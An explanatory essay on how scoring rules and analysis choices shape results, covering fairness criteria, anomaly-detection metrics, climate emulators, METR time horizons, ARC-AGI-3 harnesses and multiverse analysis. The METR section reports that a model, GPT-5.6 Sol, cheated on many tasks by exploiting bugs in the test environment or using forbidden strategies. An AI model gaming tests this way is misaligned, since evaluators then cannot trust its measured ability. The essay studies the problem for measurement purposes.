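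Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers who allowed small disparities found many models that were approximately fair by several of the conflicting criteria. COMPAS would have been a harder case. If its error rates in both groups had matched its overall rates (an FPR of 32% and an FNR of 37%), its PPV would have been 67% for Black defendants and 56% for White defendants, and someone would have had to decide whether that 11-point gap was small.

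Later theory has extended the conflict to other criteria and shown how it can sometimes be avoided. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists results showing that equal error rates also clash with a weaker form of calibration, and that both equal error rates and calibration clash with flagging the same share of each group. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to what happens when a classifier flags them, whoever sets those consequences can shift the base rates until both criteria hold. When obeying the rules is systematically harder for one group, this works only if the two groups face different consequences for being flagged, so a court that adopted such a policy would give up a more obvious kind of equal treatment.

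The base rate is also a measurement, and it can be wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake with a cut-off date had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affected the false-positive and false-negative rates, but it did affect predictive values. With the overall error rates unchanged, correcting the base rate lowers the PPV given by the formula from 0.61 to about 0.52. A team that reports PPV therefore has to be much surer of its base rate than one that reports error rates.

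Which criterion should come first probably depends mostly on what happens to the people the tool flags. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy in which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is then the difference in false-positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If that gap were ten months (an invented figure), Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would have served about two months more, on average, than their White counterparts. If a high score instead brought help finding work, a false positive would do little harm, and the false-negative rate would matter more.

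### Point adjustment in anomaly detection

Some scores do not measure what their users think they measure. A clear example is *anomaly detection*, in which software monitors the sensors in a water plant, a spacecraft or a server room and flags when something seems wrong. An event such as a leak or an attack lasts for many readings. If the score counts each reading separately, a detector that flags only the first ten minutes of a five-hour leak has a recall of 3%, even though the operator would have investigated after the first alarm.

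In 2018 researchers introduced *point adjustment* to fix this. If a detector flags at least one point during an event, the scorer counts every point in the event as detected, then calculates precision, recall and F1 as usual. The researchers reasoned, correctly, that one alert is enough for someone to act on. Point adjustment became a standard step in the field.

In a hypothetical example of this problem, a plant records 30,000 points, including ten events of 300 points each. One detector flags 1% of all points at random. Another flags half the points in eight of the ten events and raises no false alarms.

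| Detector | F1, each point counted | F1 after point adjustment | F1, each event and each false alarm counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of points at random | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Flags half the points in eight events | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The random detector flags about 30 points inside events and 270 outside them. Its chance of flagging no points in a given event is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so it hits nine or ten of the ten events. Point adjustment turns its 30 correct points into about 2,850 but leaves the false alarms at 270. This raises its precision from 10% to 91%, and it then scores higher than the useful detector.

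Point adjustment goes wrong because it counts successes by event but false alarms by point. The last column shows that crediting whole events was not itself the mistake. An operator who had to respond to 270 false alarms to catch nine or ten real events would soon switch the detector off.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, found the same thing on real data. They took five datasets that researchers in the field commonly use, including SWaT, from a scaled-down water treatment plant with 51 sensors, and WADI, from a scaled-down city water network with 123 sensors and actuators. They compared seven published detectors with a random number generator, and with a small neural network that they had never trained. These are the F1 scores:

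| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best published, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best published, unadjusted | Untrained network, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 | 0.789 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 | 0.236 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 | 0.229 |
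| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 | 0.466 |

After point adjustment, random numbers beat all seven published detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception is SMD, where events average 90 points long, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets, so a random flag is less likely to land in one.

The adjustment also changed the order of real detectors. On SWaT, THOC had an F1 of 0.880 and USAD 0.846 with point adjustment, but 0.612 and 0.791 without it. The rank correlation between adjusted and unadjusted F1 on SWaT was close to zero (0.07) across the random and untrained baselines and the methods for which earlier papers reported both scores.

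The comparison with the untrained network is more damaging, because the network did well without point adjustment. Its anomaly score is the distance between its input and output. Since its output is always close to zero, the score measures how large the sensor readings are. Many of the events in these datasets are sudden jumps in a reading, which this score detects. Kim and colleagues write that one published method, GDN, beat the untrained baselines on every dataset, but in their own results it scored lower on MSL, at 0.217 against 0.236.

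Even the unadjusted scores need a baseline. A detector that flags every point has perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of anomalous points, $a$, so its F1 is $2a/(1+a)$. On WADI, where 5.77% of the test points are anomalous, this gives 0.109, the same as the random detector's score. The two scores match just as closely on the other four datasets. An F1 of 0.2 therefore shows some skill on WADI but none on MSL or SMAP.

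All of these figures also overstate how well the detectors would perform in a plant. Kim and colleagues followed common practice in the field and gave each detector the alarm threshold that produced its best score on the test data, whereas an operator has to set the threshold before the events happen.

### Replacements for point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a fix called PA%K, which credits a whole event only if the detector flags more than K% of its points. With K at 20, the random detector in the invented case drops back to 0.02 and the useful one stays at 0.89. With K at 50, the useful detector gets no extra credit either, because it flags exactly half of each event. To avoid depending on one value of K, they suggest averaging the score over all values. On SWaT, the averaged score was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random numbers.

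Other researchers have proposed many alternatives. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, sort more than twenty scores by purpose, such as rewarding early warnings, allowing for imprecise labels or penalising alarms that waste an inspector's time. They report that the scores differ by up to a factor of ten in how well they separate genuine detectors from random guessing, and that point adjustment is among the weak ones. *DQE* (2026) proposes another score, based on whether a detector caught each event as a whole and how far in time near misses were from the event.

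Most of the evidence for these replacements came from the people who proposed them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them more independently on 250 series from a public archive, each with one event, and on five other datasets. A replacement counted as failing on a series if a detector with no skill reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. With a single random attempt, none of the replacements did badly. The worst, affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an event in time, failed on 11% of the series.

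But researchers often run a method several times with different random seeds and report the best run. When Lyu let the random detectors do the same, the replacements separated:

| Score | Fooled, one attempt | Fooled, best of 10 | Fooled, best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC, point by point | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

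AUROC, the ranking measure from the sepsis comparison, does badly here because each series has only one event. A random detector ranks that event high or low by luck, so its AUROC varies widely around 0.5, and the best of many attempts can look excellent. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over different levels of recall. A random detector's precision stays near the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34% in this archive, and extra attempts hardly raise it. Kim and colleagues recommended both measures as ways to avoid choosing a threshold, but this evidence suggests that the precision-recall measure is safer.

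Lyu's percentages depend on his reference detectors, which are mostly simple classical methods. Stronger detectors would have been harder to beat, making every score look less vulnerable to random detectors. The ordering of the scores is more convincing than the exact figures, and he found the same split between AUROC and precision-recall measures on other datasets. On one of them, NAB, however, random detectors scored misleadingly well on a precision-recall measure after many attempts.

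Before trusting a score, anyone can quickly test it by computing it for a random detector, an untrained model and a detector that flags everything. If any of them scores close to the real methods, the score cannot support a claim that those methods work. The random detector should get as many attempts as the real one, so a team that reports the best of ten training runs should compare it with the best of ten random runs. The same check applies to a language model's multiple-choice exam, where guessing among four options scores 25% on average.

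The untrained network's result on SWaT shows that a check can fail for reasons other than the choice of score. On unadjusted F1, random numbers scored far below the real detectors, but the untrained network scored almost as well as the best of them. The dataset is a more likely cause than the score, because its events are too easy to spot.

### Error on stored data and error in use

Every score so far has come from stored data, where the model's answer has no effect on the next input, but when the model is in use, its answer often does. An operator who acts on an overload warning changes the flows in the model's input an hour later, and a model that controls equipment directly changes them at once.

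Climate modellers have measured how much the choice of score can matter. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells much wider than a storm cloud, so it has to approximate how clouds heat and moisten the air inside each cell. A neural network can learn this approximation from a more detailed simulation. Researchers test the network on stored data by comparing its outputs with those of the detailed simulation. In use, however, the network's output changes the simulated atmosphere, which becomes its input at the next time step, half a simulated hour later, so small errors can build up until the simulation crashes.

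Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Noise*, trained 330 networks for each of nine designs and ran all 2,970 inside a simplified climate model for a simulated year. They expected that designs with less error on stored data would also have less error in use and crash less often. Here is their standard design, with the effect of three changes to it:

| Design | Error on stored data | Temperature error in use | Runs that finished the year |
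|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 K/day | 3.48 K | 42.7% |
| Train on absolute errors | −0.0226 K/day | +1.16 K | +32.4 points |
| Remove dropout | −0.0765 K/day | −0.967 K | −14.2 points |
| Train on three climates | No detectable change | −0.237 K | +27.3 points |

The standard design was trained to minimise squared errors, which gives large mistakes heavy weight. It also used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, usually to stop it memorising the data. Training on absolute errors, which gives large mistakes less weight, lowered the error on stored data, and so did removing dropout. A team with only that test would have adopted both changes. In use, training on absolute errors made the temperature a third less accurate but let 75% of the runs finish. Removing dropout made the temperature more accurate, but only 28.5% of the runs finished.

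Which of the two is better depends on the job. A scientist who needs one accurate year and can restart after a crash would remove dropout. For someone who needs the simulation to keep running, absolute errors look better, though Lin and colleagues caution that many runs that finished the year were still getting less accurate. They also had no meaningful error figure for runs that crashed, which could have made a design look better than it was if its worst networks crashed early. They followed the errors through the year and found that this did not explain their results.

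The third change, training on three climates, had almost the opposite result. It made no detectable difference on stored data, but in use it was the only change that improved on the standard design by every measure. A team that screened designs by their error on stored data would have had no reason to keep it.

Error on stored data can help to pick a good network within some designs, but it was a poor guide to which design to use. Among the standard networks that finished the year, those with less error on stored data also tended to have less error in use (a rank correlation of 0.86). For networks without dropout, the correlation was only 0.35.

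Testing in use requires many networks, because results vary so much from one network to the next. Lin and colleagues estimate that detecting the effect of removing dropout takes about 29 networks per design, and detecting the effect of training on three climates takes about 312. The network with the smallest temperature biases of all 2,970 came from a design that was less stable than the standard one and had more error on stored data. A team that had trained only a few networks, including that one, might well have recommended the wrong design.

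## How scoring rules change measurements of frontier AI systems

*Frontier* AI systems, the most capable of their time, are mostly language models that do their work in many steps. Whoever tests one on a long sum or a piece of programming has to decide whether to mark each step or only the finished answer. Suppose an answer has 30 steps, all of them must be right, and a mistake in one has no effect on the chance of a mistake in another. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{30}$:

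| Accuracy per step | Steps right, out of 30 | Share of whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 0.74 |

Accuracy per step rises by five points and then four from row to row, while the share of right answers rises by 17 points and then 53. Someone who looked only at the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

In 2022 researchers reported many jumps of this kind and called them *emergent abilities*. Small models did no better than chance at a task, and models above a certain size did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way the tasks were scored. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous scores and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps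 could be genuine. Textbook treatments such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still present the argument.

But a program with 29 correct steps out of 30 may not run, so whole-answer accuracy is often what a user needs. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly replies that what a score means for mastery of the task matters as well as its mathematical form. At an accuracy of 0.95 per step, nearly four in five answers are wrong, and a user who finds the model useless at that point and useful at 0.99 is seeing a real difference. Accuracy per step is better for forecasting, because anyone who had measured 0.90 and 0.95 could have worked out the whole-answer accuracy at 0.99, provided the steps were close to independent.

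Some jumps in performance also remain when researchers change the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions with two continuous measures based on the probabilities the model gave to the answers. All three scores improved only after the model's *training loss*, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and scored each model by its loss on the worst token (roughly, the worst digit) in an answer. This score still depends on the worst token but has no cut-off, and the models still fell into two clusters.

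*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, which is the total gain of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. That is below the threshold for a jump, although the last step clearly looks like one. The 2023 argument explains why a jump on a graph is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but it does not rule out such changes.

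### Cheating and the 50% time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a whole-answer score for its best-known measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time humans typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) explained in January that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, correcting the common misreading that it measures how long a model can work alone.

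METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and typically gives a model eight attempts at each. It marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, then fits a curve:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t=h$.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

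| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

In an invented example, a model makes eight attempts at a twelve-hour task. It succeeds honestly on two, fails honestly on three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the cheating attempts are discarded and 63% if cheating counts as success. Only the last is above one half, and it pushes the fitted horizon beyond twelve hours. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that without cheating the model would have done about as well on them as on the others,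 so it isn't a neutral compromise. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

The choice of scoring rule could reverse a comparison between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that at 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both, though a fair comparison would have to rescore the other models' cheating by the same rule. METR based its conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

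### Modelling choices behind the time horizon

Even without cheating, the estimate depends on the analysis. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives as 5 to 66 hours. In March 2026 METR (2026) recalculated it in several ways:

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
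| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counts as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is counterintuitive because better results lower the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently, which makes it reach 50% at a longer task length. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve, so a few failures on short tasks can add hours to the estimate.

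The adjustment in the third row deals with measurement noise. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses come within a factor of four. The guesses matter a good deal because, in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To correct for this, METR added more noise, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. It treats the result as very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

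The figures for private tasks exclude the tasks METR has published. Most of the drop comes from excluding a handful of published research-engineering tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of attempts, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how sensitive the result is to a few tasks.

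All of these estimates lie inside the original interval, though the last is barely inside it. They are therefore consistent with a horizon of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, but the specific figure of 12 hours depends on the choices varied here. Raising the required success rate to 80% has a much larger effect than any of these changes. The same fitted curve gives the 80% horizon as $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is only about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6.

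Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Equal steps on METR's graph thus do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better.

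In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should help to measure the far end of the curve more precisely, but open-ended tasks bring back the problem of scoring because people have to judge the answers.

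### The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays the games through a *harness*, a program that describes the screen to the model, carries out the model's moves and controls what information is kept from earlier moves.

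ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it gets long. OpenAI designed its models to work with both features. Here are GPT-6 Astra's scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

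| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different settings. At "high" in both columns, the gap is 45 points. Paying for more reasoning is usually worthwhile on the Standard harness but makes little difference on the Provider Adapter.

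OpenAI had already blamed the harness for the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) says the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI thinks a test should use the settings its customers use.

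ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on one they did not. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can switch on, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results and regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness, but does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

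The percentages reflect how many moves a model takes as well as which levels it finishes, so they are not shares of games solved. According to The Decoder's March account of the scoring rule, the score for each level is the human's number of moves divided by the model's, squared and capped at 1. A model would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline, or if it matched the baseline on 63% of the levels (by weight) and failed the rest. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, even though people can solve all of them.

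The human baseline also has more than one definition. In March it was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize reported that Astra, using the Provider Adapter, took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was the median player who finished the level, which is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this result "effectively reaching human parity" in OpenAI's launch announcement.

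TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large gain. The July claim that Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2% has weaker support, because it compared OpenAI's own run on the public games with Opus 5's official score.

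### When a stated purpose settles the choice

A company that wants finished software should count whole answers and treat cheating as failure, because it can't use code that exploits a flaw in a test. If its staff can't check every result, an 80% horizon is more useful than a 50% one. It should also look at the Provider Adapter score if it will run the model with those features switched on. The Standard harness is more useful to researchers who want to compare models under the same conditions, though these may hurt some models more than others.

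Sometimes none of the available scoring rules serves a measurement's purpose, even when that purpose is clear. A safety assessor, for example, may want to know the most Sol could do if it tried to solve every task honestly. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate this, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. The assessor would need to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

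Disputes about purpose are harder to settle. OpenAI and ARC Prize could agree on every number in the Astra table and still disagree about whether retained reasoning is part of the model or outside help. The answer depends on what someone means by a model's intelligence, so more test runs will not settle the question.

The argument over time horizons has a similar source. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, partly from internal OpenAI data, that METR's chart badly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. On that evidence, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is at most a few hours, well short of METR's 11.3 hours for Sol.

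Both sets of figures could be right, since METR's come mostly from self-contained tasks with clear pass marks and OpenAI's from its researchers' daily work. Naam has the better evidence for predicting how soon AI will take over research at OpenAI, but METR's tasks are more useful for comparing models from different companies because every model attempts the same ones. People who use METR's chart to forecast the automation of research assume that progress on self-contained tasks carries over to researchers' daily work, and the OpenAI figures give them reason to doubt that it carries over at the same rate.

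## Running every defensible version of an analysis

METR's five estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon came from changing one or two analysis choices at a time. A multiverse analysis varies all the contested choices together. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the name in 2016, when they reanalysed a psychology study that had linked women's menstrual cycles and relationship status to their political preferences. According to *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022), the supposed effect depended heavily on how the researchers defined "single".

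Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, set out a four-step procedure. With two more steps for reading the results, it looks like this:

1. List the decisions that could affect the conclusion.
2. List the options for each decision.
3. Strike out the options and combinations that fail the defensibility test, before anyone sees a result.
4. Run every combination that remains, and keep a record of those that crash or fail to produce an answer.
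5. Report the share of versions that supports each conclusion.
6. Find out which decision separates the versions that disagree.

The number of versions grows quickly. Eight decisions with three options each give 6,561.

### An invented case with 24 versions

Suppose a utility wants software to estimate the flow on a power line when the line's meter fails. It would use the software to fill gaps in its archive and also to stand in for the meter in the control room. It has two candidate methods, A and B, and its engineers disagree about four choices in the test:

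| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Test split | Random hours; or only weeks later than any in the training data (time-blocked) |
| Score | Average error; root-mean-square error; share of estimates more than 5% out |
| Faulty readings from other meters | Drop those hours; or fill in the readings |
| Air temperature as an input | Yes; or no |

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. A does better in 15 of them and B in nine:

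| Test split | A better | B better |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 0 |
| Time-blocked | 3 | 9 |

The result depends on the split. A wins every version with a random split but only a quarter of those with a time-blocked split, so nobody could act on its overall win rate of 62%. Like the ecologists who disagreed about forest maps, the engineers are asking two different questions. A looks better for filling gaps in the archive, and B is probably better for the control room. If the utility had wanted the software only for the control room, it should have struck out the random split at step 3, and B would have won nine of the remaining 12 versions.

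All three exceptions, where A wins on later weeks, drop the hours with faulty readings and include the temperature. A control room can't drop an hour just because another meter has failed, which is a good reason to exclude the versions that do. B then wins all six that remain for control-room use. But the engineers thought of this reason only after seeing the results, so they should report the count with and without those versions.

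### How DECIDE scores each decision

A small table is enough to find the pattern among 24 versions. For larger cases, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, offer a method called DECIDE, which compares versions that differ in only one decision. To score the test split, for example, the analyst pairs each random-split version with the time-blocked version that matches it on everything else. The analyst then measures how far the results differ within each pair, and averages over the pairs. In symbols, if $c$ is the option chosen for decision $i$, $b$ stands for all the other choices, and $f$ is the result, the *total effect* is

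$$\text{total}(i)=\operatorname{mean}_b\big[\operatorname{var}_c f(c,b)\big]$$

Swapping the two operations gives the *main effect*, which shows how much the decision matters on average:

$$\text{main}(i)=\operatorname{var}_c\big[\operatorname{mean}_b f(c,b)\big]$$

Any difference between the two comes from interactions, where the effect of one decision depends on another. In the utility's case, let $f$ be 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins. The variance of $f$ within a pair is 0.25 if the winners differ and zero if they are the same. Switching the split changes the winner in nine of 12 pairs, so its total effect is 9/12 × 0.25, or 0.188.

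| Decision | Comparisons in which the winner changes | Total effect | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test split | 9 of 12 | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| Faulty readings | 3 of 12 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| Air temperature | 3 of 12 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| Score | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the split's influence is a main effect. The choices about faulty readings and temperature matter mainly in combination, which fits the three exceptions. The choice of score has too little effect for the engineers to keep arguing about it.

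A common alternative is to fit a regression that predicts the result from the decisions, and to judge each decision's importance by its coefficient. Rewolinski and colleagues show how this can go wrong with three yes-or-no decisions. Switching either of the first two always changes accuracy by five points, but the direction depends on how the other is set. Switching the third always moves accuracy by four points in the same direction. Because the effects of the first two cancel out, a simple regression gives them no importance and ranks the third decision first. DECIDE's total effect puts the third decision last.

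The same thing happens with real data. One well-known multiverse analysis covers 1,728 versions of a study claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Whether to take the logarithm of storm damage ranks third of the seven decisions by total effect but last by main effect.

DECIDE can also look for the worst case by using the largest change instead of the average. Rewolinski and colleagues simulated 4,096 versions of an analysis in which one decision cut accuracy by 30 points when six others were all switched on, and had no effect otherwise. That decision ranked last of 12 by average change and first by largest change. A system operator might well care more about the worst-case ranking. Both rankings leave out any decision that nobody listed.

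### What happened when many teams analysed the same data

One way to find out which options people would really choose is to give several teams the same data and question. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues did this in 2018 with 29 teams, asking whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The odds ratios, cited in *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Unlike this range, the 20-to-nine split may overstate the disagreement, because two teams with similar estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

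In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported on 73 teams that had tested the same hypothesis about immigration and social policy. The teams disagreed even on the direction of the effect. According to Balaji and colleagues, the factors the organisers identified left 95.2% of the variation unexplained. Interactions between decisions may be part of the reason. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Andrea Saltelli and colleagues that found most of the variation came from combinations of decisions.

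The largest of the three projects was in finance, where Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses on the same market data. Gao and Xiao (2026) report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that the teams' estimates differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. One team's margin of error therefore leaves out another source of uncertainty of similar size. The project took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

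Each of these projects addressed a single question, perhaps chosen because it left room for disagreement. A broader project by Balazs Aczel and colleagues, which Rewolinski and colleagues describe, had analysts rework 100 published social science findings, each at least five times. Of the reanalyses, 34% closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or an opposite one. On that evidence, different analysts usually get different numbers but less often reach a different conclusion.

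### Optimisers and batch sizes

Many options in machine learning can take any value in a range, so nobody can run every version. One example is the learning rate, which sets how far a network's weights move at each training step. Bell and colleagues ran a sample of versions and fitted a statistical model to predict the results in between. They chose each new batch of runs to reduce the uncertainty in its predictions as much as possible.

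Bell and colleagues used this method on a dispute about *optimisers*, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. A 2017 paper reported that an older optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, beat the popular Adam, but later researchers found settings where it did not. Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier with both optimisers, using 96 combinations of the learning rate and epsilon, a small constant in Adam. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates. Adam did better at rates below about 0.001 and, less certainly, at the highest rates. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between the two optimisers, and epsilon for almost none.

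This is a reversal if both learning rates are defensible. However, each comparison used the same learning rate for both optimisers. A developer who will tune each optimiser separately needs to compare SGD at its best rate with Adam at its best rate. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimiser may then make little difference.

The other case was a "generalization gap", in which networks trained on larger batches of examples seemed to do worse on new data. Of 224 training runs, 100 converged and fitted the training data closely enough to use. On two image datasets and with three network designs, larger batches did not reduce accuracy as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. A team that raised only the batch size could therefore find a gap that a team raising both would not. The evidence is narrow because the two datasets are closely related and no network learned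 anything useful on a third.

### 3,072 versions of a software study

The most striking result of this kind comes from Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*. They re-ran a study of 685 open-source projects that had adopted continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests changes to a program. The original study, which Cassee had led, found that a year later developers discussed each other's code less during reviews but made just as many changes to it. Cassee and Feldt varied nine decisions, such as the length of each time period and the rounding of numbers. Only six of the 3,072 versions matched the original on all four outcomes. The rest divided roughly equally into three groups:

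- versions that failed to confirm at least one of the original claims
- versions that supported at least one opposite claim
- versions in which at least one of the four statistical models could not be fitted.

The figures are less damning than they look, partly because "opposite" includes any version that found a significant effect where the original analysis found none. Most of the opposite results concerned the two outcomes on which the original had found no significant effect. The rule that all four outcomes must match is also strict. If each outcome matched in 20% of versions, independently of the others, all four would match in only 0.16%, or about five versions in 3,072. The two outcomes on discussion matched in about 20% of versions, and the other two in far fewer.

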